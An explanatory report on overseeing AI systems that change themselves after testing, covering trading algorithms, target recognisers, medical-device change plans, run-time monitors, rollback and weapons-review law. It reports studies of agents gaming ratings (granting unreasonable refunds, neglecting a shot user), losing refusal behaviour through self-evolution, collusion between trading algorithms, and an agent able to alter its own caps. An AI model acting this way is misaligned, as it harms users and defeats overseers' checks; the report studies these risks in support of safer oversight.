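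That comparison favours the conventional method, since a real trader can't be sure of having the right equations. It still suggests that a would-be manipulator who understands the market well gains little from an algorithm that has to discover everything for itself. Wellman nevertheless expects manipulators to adopt the latest tools. He told WatersTechnology that "supercharged manipulation is likely" (*AI expert warns of algo-based market manipulation*). The danger particular to learning algorithms is that a firm might end up with a manipulative strategy it never sought.

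### Whose intent?

Traders often cancel orders for legitimate reasons, so US law defines spoofing by the trader's intent to cancel the order before execution. If a person tells an algorithm to spoof, that person has the intent. If staff notice that an algorithm has begun to spoof and leave it running, a prosecutor can at least argue intent from what they knew. But if the firm asked only for profit and nobody examined the strategy that emerged, there may be no one who had the required intent.

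Azzutti and Stiehl, in *Machine Learning, Market Manipulation, and Collusion on Capital Markets*, argue that liability rules built on intent and causation may stop working for autonomous algorithms that people can't interpret. Causation is hard to prove because investigators may be unable to establish why the algorithm placed an order, or which of the developers' actions led to it. Azzutti and Stiehl also note that such algorithms conflict with existing rules, which at least on paper require trading algorithms to behave in predictable, controllable and explainable ways. They wrote that most trading systems still combined people and machines, so investigators could often examine what a person knew.

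The gap is narrower in the European Union, where market abuse rules also cover orders that are likely to give misleading signals, and regulators don't always have to prove intent. This helps with manipulation, but an algorithm sends no misleading signal by merely buying a little less than it could.

Collusion has its own legal difficulty because competition authorities, according to Dou and colleagues, look for explicit communication or evidence of shared intent, and algorithms that learn to punish each other leave neither. If investigators could obtain both algorithms, they could still discover the punishment by running them together. When the collusion comes from the shared bias, there is no punishment to discover. Brown objects to the paper by asking, "How can you have wrongdoing without intent?", and a prosecutor would face the same question.

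### Remedies and their costs

Regulators could limit how much an algorithm remembers or how complex it is. In the simulation with light noise trading, removing the previous price from the algorithms' memory ended the collusion. But Dou and colleagues warn that such limits can worsen the bias against aggressive trading, so a rule that prevented collusion in one market could increase it in another. The regulator would have to know which mechanism was causing the collusion, and that depends on market conditions that can change.

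Locking the algorithm after training wouldn't remove what it had already learned. If its table contains a punishment rule, the algorithm will keep applying that rule. The firm would also lose the benefits of adaptation.

Regulators could also judge trading by its effects instead of the intent behind it. This is fairly practical for manipulation, since investigators can compare a firm's orders with its other holdings and ask whether the trades made sense on their own. It is much harder for collusion. Dou and colleagues can calculate Δ because they built the market and know what traders would earn under full competition. A regulator has only the actual profits, and a 10% increase could easily come from better forecasts. Informed traders also hold back in a competitive market to avoid moving the price against themselves, so a rule against restraint would catch ordinary trading. A firm's own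 controls would probably miss the problem too, since an algorithm that trades slightly less than it could doesn't exceed any order limit.

Regulators could instead require firms to test algorithms together before use, forcing one to deviate and watching how the others respond. This is the most direct way to find learned punishment. One full experiment by Dou and colleagues used 400 processor cores for up to six hours, which a large firm could easily afford. Confidentiality is a bigger obstacle, because the test needs algorithms from competing firms, none of which would want to hand theirs over. A regulator could run the test itself, but it would need specialist staff and would have to repeat the test whenever one of the algorithms changed.

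A less burdensome option is for a firm to stop rewarding its trading algorithm for gains on benchmark-linked holdings. This removes the incentive to manipulate the benchmark in Shearer and Rauterberg's simulation, but the algorithm would be worse at legitimate hedging, which requires taking those holdings into account. The change also wouldn't prevent collusion, because the algorithms in Dou and colleagues' experiments learned to collude when rewarded only for their own trading profit.

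Azzutti and colleagues prefer rules that vary with the risk of each use and cover an algorithm from design to operation, combining checks beforehand with enforcement afterwards. A simple forecasting tool would then avoid the scrutiny that an autonomous trader needs. But a regulator would have to identify the risky uses in advance, and could not tell from a Q-learning trader's reward or starting code which strategy it would learn.

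## Why test results lapse when a system changes

A test provides evidence about the version tested, under the conditions of the test. Once a system makes a lasting change to itself, the version in use is untested. It may be better or worse than the old one, and the old results can't show which.

Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, draws on decades of work on safety software to apply this point to language models. A reliability claim covers a particular version, pattern of use and way of judging failures, and a change in any of them can undermine it. The version includes the model, its instructions, the material it can search and any filters around it. A trading agent with fixed instructions therefore stays locked only as long as the supplier does not change the underlying model. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences between versions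 of ChatGPT released only months apart.

Rerunning old test cases, known as regression testing, gives limited reassurance. These tests look for faults, but the number of faults is a poor predictor of how often a system will fail. Zhao describes a study of nine large IBM products in which about a third of the faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years. A changed system could pass every old test and still fail more often than before, if the change introduced a fault that affects a common situation the tests don't cover.

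### 2,995 trials without a failure

Suppose a recogniser must misidentify fewer than 1 object in 1,000. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at exactly 0.001, that chance first drops below 5% at 2,995 trials:

0.999²⁹⁹⁵ ≈ 0.04996

The documentation for `reliability`, a software library for engineers, gives the same number. Here, "95% confidence" means that a recogniser that fails 1 time in 1,000 or more would pass this test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a recogniser that passes has a 95% chance of being good enough. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that to calculate that chance, an assessor must also say how likely the system was to be good enough before it was tested.

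Even a recogniser that fails only 1 time in 10,000 would have at least one failure in about 26% of such tests. If one failure occurs, the tester needs about 4,740 trials in total to support the same claim.

A system that changes every day would need about 1.1 million trials a year. At one minute per trial, each test would take 50 hours, so the system would have changed twice before the test ended. If testers instead run 100 trials a day for 30 days and see no failures, they can claim that the average failure rate of the 30 versions is below 1 in 1,000. But they have only 100 trials of the latest version, enough to claim that its failure rate is below about 3%.

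The trials must also be independent. Zhao warns that 2,000 related responses may contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones. Thousands of price forecasts made on the same morning are based on the same news and market, so they can't replace thousands of separate trials.

### When old evidence still counts

Some evidence remains valid after a change because the change doesn't affect it. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) gives a formal method for tracing which safety claims depend on the part that changed and checking whether the old evidence still supports them. If a weapon's recogniser changes, for example, a test of the weapon's mechanical safety catch is probably still valid, but a test of how well the recogniser tells tanks from buses no longer is.

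An assessor may have reasons to believe that the changed part of a system is no worse than the part it replaced. Engineers have long used the record of an older machine to assess its replacement, though Littlewood, Salako and colleagues note in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that software makes this harder. Zhao and colleagues calculated how such a belief affects the testing a self-driving car needs. They wanted 95% confidence that the car kills people no more often than human drivers do, about once in 92 million miles. Their assessor starts 90% confident that the first version, A, is 100 times safer than that. A then needs to drive 69 million miles without a death. The table shows how many more miles an updated version, B, needs after A has driven that far. The last column rescales the distances to a target of 1 failure in 1,000, for which A would have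 needed about 750 trials.

| Confidence that B is no worse than A | Further miles without a death | Equivalent trials |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | About 19 million | About 210 |
| 80% | About 170 million | About 1,850 |

At 80% confidence, B needs more testing than A did, because the assessor started with a strong belief in A's design but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. The method also assumes the worst case that fits the assessor's stated beliefs, so a less cautious calculation would require fewer miles.

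Daily changes would weaken even strong confidence that a system is still safe. If each update independently has a 99% chance of doing no harm, the chance that 30 updates all do no harm is 74%. An assessor would also need to justify the 99% figure, which is hard to do for a learned model. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) argues that data from earlier versions probably can't support a claim about a machine-learning component, because people can't explain how the model works. Zhao and colleagues put more trust in simple safety subsystems that don't learn, such as one that brings a car to a stop, because engineers can verify them by conventional means.

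### New learning erases old skills

A neural network uses many of the same parameters for different skills, so training that improves one skill can damage another. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose the right weight for the one-weight forecaster described earlier is 0.7 in calm markets and 0.3 in turbulent ones. A long turbulent spell moves the weight to about 0.3. When calm returns and the input is 2, the forecaster predicts 0.6, although before the turbulence it would have correctly predicted 1.4. A large network can represent both relations, but ordinary training doesn't protect the old one unless old examples stay in the data.

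In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) taught a language model with 1.3 billion parameters 1,000 new facts, one at a time. They then retested it on general questions it could answer before. When training could alter every parameter, its score fell by 89%. With LoRA, a common method that trains a small addition to the model, the score fell by 71%.

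Their own method, sparse memory finetuning, held the loss to 11%, and the model learned the new facts at least as well. The method gives the model a million memory slots and, for each fact, changes only the 500 slots that the fact uses much more than ordinary text does. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026) tried it on a smaller model in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. The model's score on medical exam questions rose by 2.5 percentage points, and its results on two checks for forgetting changed by about one point or less. The conventional methods raised the exam score more but caused clear forgetting on both checks. So forgetting is partly avoidable, though perhaps the model then learns less.

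These are small models answering questions, and the losses could be quite different in a weapon's recogniser. But all three of Lin and colleagues' methods would have looked successful in a test of the new facts alone.

### Feedback that rewards the wrong thing

A feedback signal usually measures only part of what people want. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated a customer-service agent that remembered its past cases and the ratings customers gave it. Every ten rounds they tested it on ten requests. Its behaviour was stable until it suddenly collapsed at round 60. They found in the logs that, some time after round 50, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then begun to associate refunds with high ratings. Ten requests are a small sample, so the exact timing is uncertain. Still, the agent's good result at round 50 was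 out of date by round 60.

In a larger test, Shao and colleagues gave seven leading models memories of past successes in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good ratings, against the interests of the user or the business. When a user had been shot, one agent offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. Without the memories, none of the models took such shortcuts. The researchers wrote the memories to encourage the shortcuts, so the figure shows how susceptible the models are and can't be used to predict how often this would happen in real use.

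A trading program can receive misleading feedback even if its profits are accurately recorded. For example, a strategy might earn $1 on 99 days out of 100 and lose $150 on the other, for an average loss of 51 cents a day. It would still have a 55% chance of going 60 trading days without a loss, and a program that learned from daily profit would probably put more money into it during such a run.

### Data that the system's own actions produce

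A system's actions also affect the data it receives. Suppose a recogniser scans an area with 100 tanks and misses the 20 that are under camouflage nets. If analysts label only what it detects, the next set of training data will contain no netted tanks, and a test drawn from the same data will show no misses. A trading program has a similar problem when its own buying pushes up a price and it treats the rise as proof that its forecast was right.

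Shao and colleagues studied a coding agent that stored summaries of the strategies it had used, while its underlying model stayed fixed. After three rounds of ordinary software repairs, the share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that succeeded rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Checking only the agent's repairs would not have revealed this change.

They also tested models that had changed their own parameters by inventing coding problems and solving them. Every model became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual in the two models that the researchers followed through 200 training steps. The models were probably forgetting a skill that they never practised in their own data. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's rate of safe answers only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below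 its rate before the self-training.

Periodic tests have a fair chance of catching a gradual decline like this one, but they are much less useful against a sudden change like the refund agent's, which can begin and cause damage between two tests.

### Feedback that an opponent corrupts

An opponent who can influence the feedback a system learns from can affect its next version without touching its software. In a market, other traders produce the prices from which a program learns. In a war, the enemy controls much of what a sensor detects. An opponent can also wait until a test is over before planting a false reading.

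Statistical testing gives little protection against an opponent who looks for a situation that makes a system fail and then repeats it. The 2,995 trials estimate how often a system fails when situations arise by chance. A failure that would occur once in a million random trials could happen every time an opponent provokes it. Zhao therefore treats security as a separate matter that needs its own evidence.

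Shao and colleagues tested something close to corrupted feedback. They made 371 samples by hiding malicious code in copies of popular software projects, then asked agents to turn the projects into tools for their own use. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3% of the time. When the researchers told it to check whether each project was safe, it refused 69% of the time. False feedback may be easier or harder to detect than hostile code, but the experiment suggests that a system that can extend itself won't necessarily check what it adds.

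### What prices and battlefields reveal

Every calculation so far assumes that somebody can tell whether a trial failed. Engineers call the procedure for deciding this an oracle. If an oracle misses half of all failures, 2,995 trials with no recorded failure support an upper limit of only 1 in 500 on the failure rate.

A single market price provides very little evidence of whether a forecasting method works, even though the price is available within moments and undisputed. If a method correctly predicts the direction of a price 52% of the time, a tester needs about 3,900 independent forecasts to have an 80% chance of distinguishing it from a coin toss at the usual 95% standard. Collecting them takes more than 15 years at one forecast each trading day, and over three centuries at one a month. High-frequency traders can collect that many much sooner, though related forecasts provide less evidence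 than independent ones. A program that revises a slow strategy every week will therefore be reacting mostly to noise, even if its price data are accurate.

Investigators may never learn whether a weapon identified its target correctly. The target may have burned, or lie in territory the attacker can't reach, and the people who report on a strike may have reasons to call it a success. Suppose a weapon makes 100 strikes and investigators can establish what it hit in 30 of them, finding 28 correct identifications and two mistakes. The error rate in those 30 is about 7%, but the rate across all 100 could be anywhere from 2% to 72%, depending on the other 70. Learning from the 30 would be reasonable if they were a random sample, but they probably aren't, since a vehicle in the open is easier both to identify and to inspect afterwards.

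The quality of feedback also depends on what the system is learning. A gun that corrects its aim can often use the spot where its last shell landed, which a drone or radar may detect. But that spot doesn't show whether the target was the right one, so the gun could become very accurate at hitting the wrong vehicles. On a test range, people know what every target is, so the feedback on identification is excellent, but the targets aren't trying to deceive anyone.

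### Locked systems go out of date too

Locking a system doesn't keep its test results valid, because the conditions it works in may change. Zhao reports that GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. If users asked nine questions of the first kind for every one of the second, it would answer about 87% correctly. If the mix shifted to half and half, its accuracy would fall to 73% with no change in the model. In another study that Zhao cites, an older model's accuracy varied by up to 76 percentage points depending on how questions were laid out, even though their meaning stayed the same.

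*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much earlier evidence still counts when only the conditions change. In its example, a self-driving car has driven without failure in winter, and the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones. More winter driving would have added little because the benefit levels off.

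Neither calculation follows a locked system through time, and the evidence that does is mixed. Returns fell after launch among the exchange-traded funds described earlier, and both decay and the choice of lucky strategies may explain part of the drop. However, the exchange-rate rules that Neely, Weller and Dittmar evolved still earned excess returns after their training data ended. Gao and colleagues judge the static nature of language models to be a "critical bottleneck", but they don't measure any decline. For weapons, there is mainly the plausible prediction, described earlier, that enemies will make recognition data obsolete.

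A locked system and one that updates itself can have similar average error rates but very different risks. Suppose a locked recogniser starts with an error rate of 1%, which rises by half a percentage point a month as the enemy changes its camouflage. After six months it is 4%. A second recogniser updates itself every month. Each update normally keeps its error rate at 1%, but has a 2% chance of raising it to 30% for good. After six months its expected error rate is about 4.3%. A commander can expect the locked recogniser to get moderately worse, whereas the other has an 89% chance of still being at 1% and an 11% chance of being dangerous. Testing each update before release would catch most of the bad ones, but the recogniser in use would get worse by half a percentage point for each month the test takes, as the locked one does.

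## Limiting what a system may change without human review

Anyone who lets a system adapt has to decide which changes can take effect before a person reviews them. The strictest rule allows none. Less strict rules allow changes within a range that people approved beforehand, or almost any change as long as something else can override or undo it.

### Locking between releases

China's medical-device regulator, the NMPA, does not allow a device to learn while it is in use and requires identical inputs to give identical results, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A manufacturer that changes the algorithm itself normally has to go back to the regulator. If the manufacturer only retrains the algorithm on new data, it has to go back when there is a statistically significant difference in performance from the last registered version.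 Otherwise, it handles the change through its own quality system.

Locking prevents a system from changing itself, but it requires staff who can rebuild and test new versions, and it does nothing about changes in the outside world. The Chinese rule also has a weakness, because statistical significance depends on the size of the test. If accuracy fell from 90% to 82% between two separate tests of 100 images, the difference would not be significant at the usual 95% standard. With 10,000 images in each test, even a fall from 90% to 89% would be significant. Unless the regulator also sets a minimum sample size, a manufacturer with a small test could treat a serious decline as a minor change.

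### Running a new version in parallel

In a parallel trial, the new version receives the same live inputs as the current one, and software records the new version's decisions without carrying them out. The trial requires extra computing power and somebody who can find out which version was right. To compare the versions, that person needs to examine only the cases where their decisions differ.

Two versions of a system may disagree on few cases. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from chest scans. They ran both versions on past records of the same 300 patients rather than in a live trial, but the logic is the same. The versions disagreed about only 10 patients. The new one was right about 228 patients and the old one about 222.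 Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Fibresolve.

A reviewer who looks only at cases where the two versions disagree won't see the errors that both make. Of the 83 patients who had the disease, the old version missed 49 and the new one 46, and few of these misses would appear among the disagreements. Among patients whose lungs still worked well, both versions found only 11.8% of cases.

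A parallel trial suits a recogniser, since analysts can check its labels without anyone firing. A trading firm learns less from one, because orders that never reach the market can't move prices or make rivals react. Two algorithms that had learned to punish each other, as in the simulations by Dou and colleagues, might look harmless in parallel trials. As with any test, the result no longer applies if the new version keeps learning after release.

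### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of future changes together with a medical device. The manufacturer sets them out in a predetermined change control plan. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts:

- The **description of modifications** lists each planned change and the reason for it.
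- The **modification protocol** explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the results that a new version must achieve.
- The **impact assessment** weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes combined.

The FDA recommends that a plan be limited to a small number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. A plan might cover retraining on more scans of the same type, or accepting images from another make of scanner, but the device's intended use has to stay the same. If a new version fails its test because of the change itself, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release that version. A significant change that falls outside the plan or departs from the agreed method will probably need a new application.

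The FDA will consider a plan that covers changes the software makes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far these changes can go. The plan must state whether every copy of the device will change in the same way or each will adapt to its own hospital, and what local conditions would justify a difference. A military would face the same question with drones that learn separately.

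The protocol should compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, because small losses can add up. Fibresolve's plan allowed the new version to be up to 10 percentage points worse than the old one, a margin that the company had to set in advance and that the new version easily met. If ten successive updates each lost two points, each could pass a comparison with its predecessor, but together they would lose 20. Comparing each version with the original would stop the decline much earlier. The FDA also wants test data kept apart from the data used in development. But a company that repeatedly chose updates by their scores on the same 300 patients would gradually overfit to those patients, as happens with backtests.

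### How manufacturers have used these plans

The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the agency's rules otherwise assume a device will stay largely unchanged after review. The FDA's current guidance dates from August 2025. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, summarise it in much the same terms as the 2024 text, saying that changes covered by a plan need no new application but some others still do. In a webinar on the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), officials stressed that the guidance isn't binding and that plans are optional. But departing from an approved plan can put a manufacturer in breach of the law. The agency also has draft guidance for all types of medical devices, and Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care* lists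 finishing it among the agency's priorities for 2026.

Few manufacturers have used the option. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) reports plans for only 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. The researchers believe that unidentified barriers are holding manufacturers back, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

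Other counts are higher. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices in 2024. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a preprint, found another 22 in radiology in 2025. Those two figures already add up to 50, so the studies must be counting differently. A likely reason is that the FDA's database and the device's own summary did not match for 9 of the 34 radiology devices examined in the preprint.

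The public summaries for those radiology devices mentioned no continuous monitoring and no decline in performance that would trigger retraining. The confidential plans may contain both. An outsider can see that the FDA approved some future changes, but often cannot tell how anyone would notice if one went wrong.

### Whether weapons or trading could meet the conditions

An approved range works best for a change that people can describe in advance, limit and test. A gun's aiming correction might qualify. A plan could let the correction move by at most 2 mils from its tested value, and only after 20 observed impacts. Engineers could test both ends of that range before the gun entered service.

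A target recogniser is harder to cover with such a plan. The plan could allow retraining on new images of vehicles already on its list, but nobody can specify in detail how the enemy will next change its camouflage. Adding a new category of target would probably go beyond the system's original purpose. Testing would also require reliable correct answers to check the system against. In the Fibresolve study, doctors had surgical tissue from 94.7% of the patients to help settle the diagnosis, but few armies could verify their strikes as thoroughly.

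In trading, a plan could easily limit how far a forecasting model's weights may move. It is harder to find test data that represent next month's market. Researchers often fall short even with past data. Of the 80 studies of trading agents that Xia and colleagues reviewed, only 48 reported dealing with the bias that comes from testing only on companies that survived. Commercial firms may do better, but a plan would have to include evidence that they did.

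EvolveTrade, the agent that rewrites its own instructions, would not meet the FDA's conditions, because its developers left almost all of those instructions open to change. They could instead let it choose among five policies that people had tested, but that would lose much of the benefit of letting it rewrite itself. The medical precedent is also weakest for systems like this, because as of June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

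The EU AI Act also exempts changes that a provider defined during the original assessment. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed the definition must be. A plan that allowed "improvements to targeting accuracy", for example, would permit almost any change.

### A fixed monitor that takes over

Engineers can restrict what a program is able to do instead of how it changes. In run-time assurance, a complex controller normally operates the machine. If a monitor detects that the machine is close to an unsafe state, a switch hands control to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. This design is called the Simplex architecture. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) explains that engineers first used it where the high-performance controller could not provide the necessary guarantees, and later adapted it to neural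 networks.

Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres and its learning controller has put it into a descent of 20 metres a second. The safe controller can reduce that speed by 5 metres a second every second, so it needs four seconds and 40 metres to level out. If the monitor checks twice a second, the drone could fall another 10 metres between checks. The switch to the safe controller therefore has to be set at 150 metres, or at 280 metres if the drone is descending at 40 metres a second.

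The monitor needs only the drone's height and speed and a limit on its acceleration, so it doesn't matter what the learning controller has learned since Monday. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends such monitors because realistic learning systems still can't be completely verified. The update process must not be able to change the monitor or the safe controller. EvolveTrade's update process was able to change the caps that the system had written for itself.

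Flight tests suggest that a monitor for an adaptive flight controller would need to check both pitch and roll. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) describes a project that flew an F-15B fighter from 2006 to 2008 with a neural network that learned in flight. The trials used pilots' ratings and performance measurements to compare the aircraft's handling with and without the network. With simulated structural damage, the network improved control of pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. With faults in the control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement in pitch to occasional rolling oscillations, which the pilot's corrections made worse. A monitor that checked only pitch would have missed these oscillations. The trials did not test a switch that could override the network.

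A monitor could stop a weapon from firing outside a marked area or after a set time. It could not easily check whether the target is a tank, because that would take a second recogniser, which engineers can't verify the way they can verify a rule about height. The safe action may also be unclear. Holding fire is usually safe for a drone searching for vehicles, but not for a gun defending a ship against an incoming missile.

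A trading monitor can cap orders and holdings, or stop the program with a kill switch. Stopping leaves the firm with whatever it owns, so a safe controller may also have to sell those holdings gradually. Such limits, like the mandate in Vibe-Trading, can prevent a sudden large loss but not a long series of small ones.

### Going back to an earlier version

The loosest arrangement lets a change take effect and restores the previous version if results get worse. This requires saved versions, a metric that triggers the restoration, and a change log. For each change, the log should record the time, the old and new values, the data behind the change and any test results. Without the log, staff might know that the system was better last week but not which of 200 changes to undo.

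Suppose a bad update raises a recogniser's error rate from 1% to 3%. The recogniser makes 350 identifications a week, people check them all, and software restores the old version after any week with eight or more errors. False alarms would occur in about 3% of normal weeks. The software would have just over an 80% chance of undoing the bad update after its first week, but by then the recogniser would have made about ten errors. If people could check only 105 of the 350 identifications, restoring the old version after four or more errors would give a similar rate of false alarms, but the chance of catching the update in the first week would fall to about 39%.

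Restoring the old parameters may not undo a bad update. If false feedback caused the update and stays in the training data, the system could learn the same mistake again. Errors can also remain in an agent's memory, so staff need to restore or clean that data as well. The earlier version may itself have become outdated, which could be why the system changed.

### Forty changes a day

Suppose a system makes 40 changes a day and a person needs 30 minutes to review each one. Two people working eight hours a day can review 32 of them, so after 20 working days there will be 160 changes that nobody has examined. The system either falls behind while those changes wait for approval or is already using them without review.

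The organisation could review a random sample of changes. Checking eight a day takes four hours, but a single bad change has an 80% chance of going unreviewed. Sampling is better at finding recurring problems. If the system made one bad change a day for ten days, the reviewers would have an 89% chance of selecting at least one.

Reviewers could rank changes by risk and check the riskiest first. This can miss changes that are harmless individually but risky together. If only changes of more than 5% go to a reviewer, the system could raise the same number by 1% forty times, a total increase of 49%, without any review. The software should therefore measure each change against the last version a person reviewed.

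The controller that Lowrance and colleagues propose ranks a recogniser's detections by score, which leaves high-scoring mistakes unseen. Developers would also review detections with middling scores as possible training examples, but these wouldn't include the high-scoring mistakes.

**Automated review** can check all 40 changes, but only for faults that somebody thought to test for. A language model can look for a wider range of faults, but the malicious-code test by Shao and colleagues suggests that it is still not a dependable reviewer.

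A combination of automated testing and human review seems best. Software could test each day's 40 changes, and a person could spend six hours reviewing the eight riskiest and four chosen at random from the rest. After 20 days, the random reviews would cover 80 changes. If none were bad, the organisation could be 95% confident that fewer than about 4% of the lower-risk changes were bad. There could still be up to about 20 bad changes among the 560 that nobody had read.

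### What human reviewers catch

One person could review all 40 changes in eight hours, at 12 minutes each, but would probably catch fewer mistakes. One reason is automation bias. People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to overlook problems it doesn't flag, and sometimes follow its advice when other evidence contradicts it. A reviewer who has approved 200 good changes in a row has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

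Reviewers may also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues cite studies in which experts judged whether patients had the lung disease that Fibresolve detects. Their agreement scored between 0.48 and 0.65, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. These doctors were making diagnoses rather than checking a machine under time pressure, so the figures are only indirect evidence. Still, if trained specialists often disagree about a scan, a single hurried analyst is a weak safeguard against a recogniser's errors.

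Lowrance and colleagues suggest giving several officers the authority to approve attacks, and letting a busy headquarters pass targets to another one, so that the final human decision doesn't cause delays. This gives each officer more time per target. It does less to make the check independent, because the second headquarters may be looking at the same image with the same label.

An organisation can test its reviewers by planting bad changes among the real ones, in a copy of the system that can't do harm. If reviewers catch 16 of 20 planted changes, their true detection rate is probably between 56% and 94%. Repeating the test at 30 minutes and at 12 minutes would show how the faster pace affects that rate. The planted changes need to resemble real failures, since obvious ones would make the reviewers look better than they are.

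### Undoing a trade and undoing a strike

A firm can often offset a bad trade. If its program wrongly buys 10,000 shares at $50 and staff sell them a few minutes later at $49.80, the firm loses $2,000 plus fees. An exchange may also cancel a trade made at an obviously wrong price. Neither remedy is complete, because selling a very large holding pushes the price down and increases the loss, and other traders who reacted to the mistake don't get their money back.

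Nobody can undo a strike, and restoring the earlier software afterwards protects only later targets. But many of the steps before a strike are reversible. A drone can stop tracking a vehicle, an officer can remove a target from a list, and operators can call off some munitions in flight. Human review is most valuable just before the last reversible step, provided the reviewer has enough time and some information that did not come from the target-recognition software.

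This difference affects which limits are sufficient. A trading firm can risk $10,000 on an unproven update, relying on a monitor and a quick return to the old version. A military can't keep the stakes that small when an update affects whether a system identifies a vehicle as a tank or a bus, so it would need to test the update in parallel or on a range before any weapon used it.

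## International law on weapons that change after review

Most states have a treaty duty to examine whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 doesn't define "new", so lawyers disagree about how far a weapon can change before it needs another review.

### What Article 36 requires

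A state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon must determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use, not every possible misuse, and can approve it with conditions. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, imagines a driverless vehicle, armed with a machine gun, that distinguishes soldiers from civilians accurately at low speed in good weather but much less accurately at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist so that they use the vehicle only in suitable conditions.

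The duty also covers new "means of warfare", meaning equipment that isn't a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. In Buchan's view, software that suggests targets therefore needs a review even if officers make every final decision, but software that only maps terrain does not. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems.

Article 36 binds the more than 170 states that have joined the Protocol, though fewer than 20 countries are known to review new weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined, but both carry out reviews. The US government says it does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects a duty on all states. Buchan argues that every state has a narrower duty, because the Geneva Conventions require states to ensure respect for international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Under that duty, states would have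 to review a weapon before it enters service, but not during its development.

States can choose their own review procedure. A committee, a single official or even a battlefield commander can conduct the review if they have the legal expertise. States usually keep the results secret, so outsiders can rarely tell how thorough a review was.

### When a changed weapon counts as new

Official guidance differs on which changes require a new review. British policy calls for one after any change in a system's use or capability. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross covers weapons whose function has changed and weapons modified since their review. Buchan would require a new review only after a "material" change. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count, but changing defensive software so that it pursued attackers into their own networks would.

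If a gun shifts its aiming correction by a tenth of a mil, the British wording could cover this as a small change in capability, but the change probably isn't material in Buchan's sense. A drone that began attacking a new category of vehicle would need a review under any of these rules.

It shouldn't matter whether a person or the weapon made the change, since the legal risk is the same. But an engineer who modifies a weapon knows it has changed and can consult a lawyer, while a self-modifying weapon could cross the threshold for a new review without anyone noticing.

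Australia's answer is to keep reviewing autonomous weapons for as long as they are in service. Buchan rejects continuous review because Article 36 requires a review only when a weapon is new. The two positions may be closer in practice, because somebody has to keep testing a learning weapon to find out if it has changed materially. Under Buchan's approach, engineers could do this testing and consult lawyers only when necessary. That would save lawyers' time, but engineers might miss a change that matters legally. For example, a recogniser's overall accuracy could rise from 90% to 92% while it became more likely to mistake buses for tanks.

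### Why repeated reviews have limits

McFarland and Assaad (2023) examine whether a state can lawfully use a weapon that keeps learning, if lawyers review it repeatedly. Their argument has five premises:

1. A state must assess a weapon before using it. If the weapon selects its own targets, the assessment must cover targeting law, including the duty to distinguish civilians from combatants. Weapons reviews normally leave this to the people who use the weapon.
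2. A weapon that learns in use may later behave in ways its reviewers never examined.
3. A single advance review can rarely cover all of these possibilities. Reviewers would have to predict what the weapon will encounter, how it will change in response, and whether its new behaviour will be lawful.
4. A changed weapon can count as new, so the state can review it again after deployment.
5. Article 36 is meant to prevent unlawful use. If lawyers examine a behaviour only after the weapon has used it in combat, the review comes too late.

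They conclude that each review must cover both the weapon's current behaviour and anything it might reasonably learn before the next review. If reviewers can be confident enough that the weapon will stay within that range of behaviour, the series of reviews satisfies Article 36. Otherwise, the reviewers must restrict what it learns or review it sooner.

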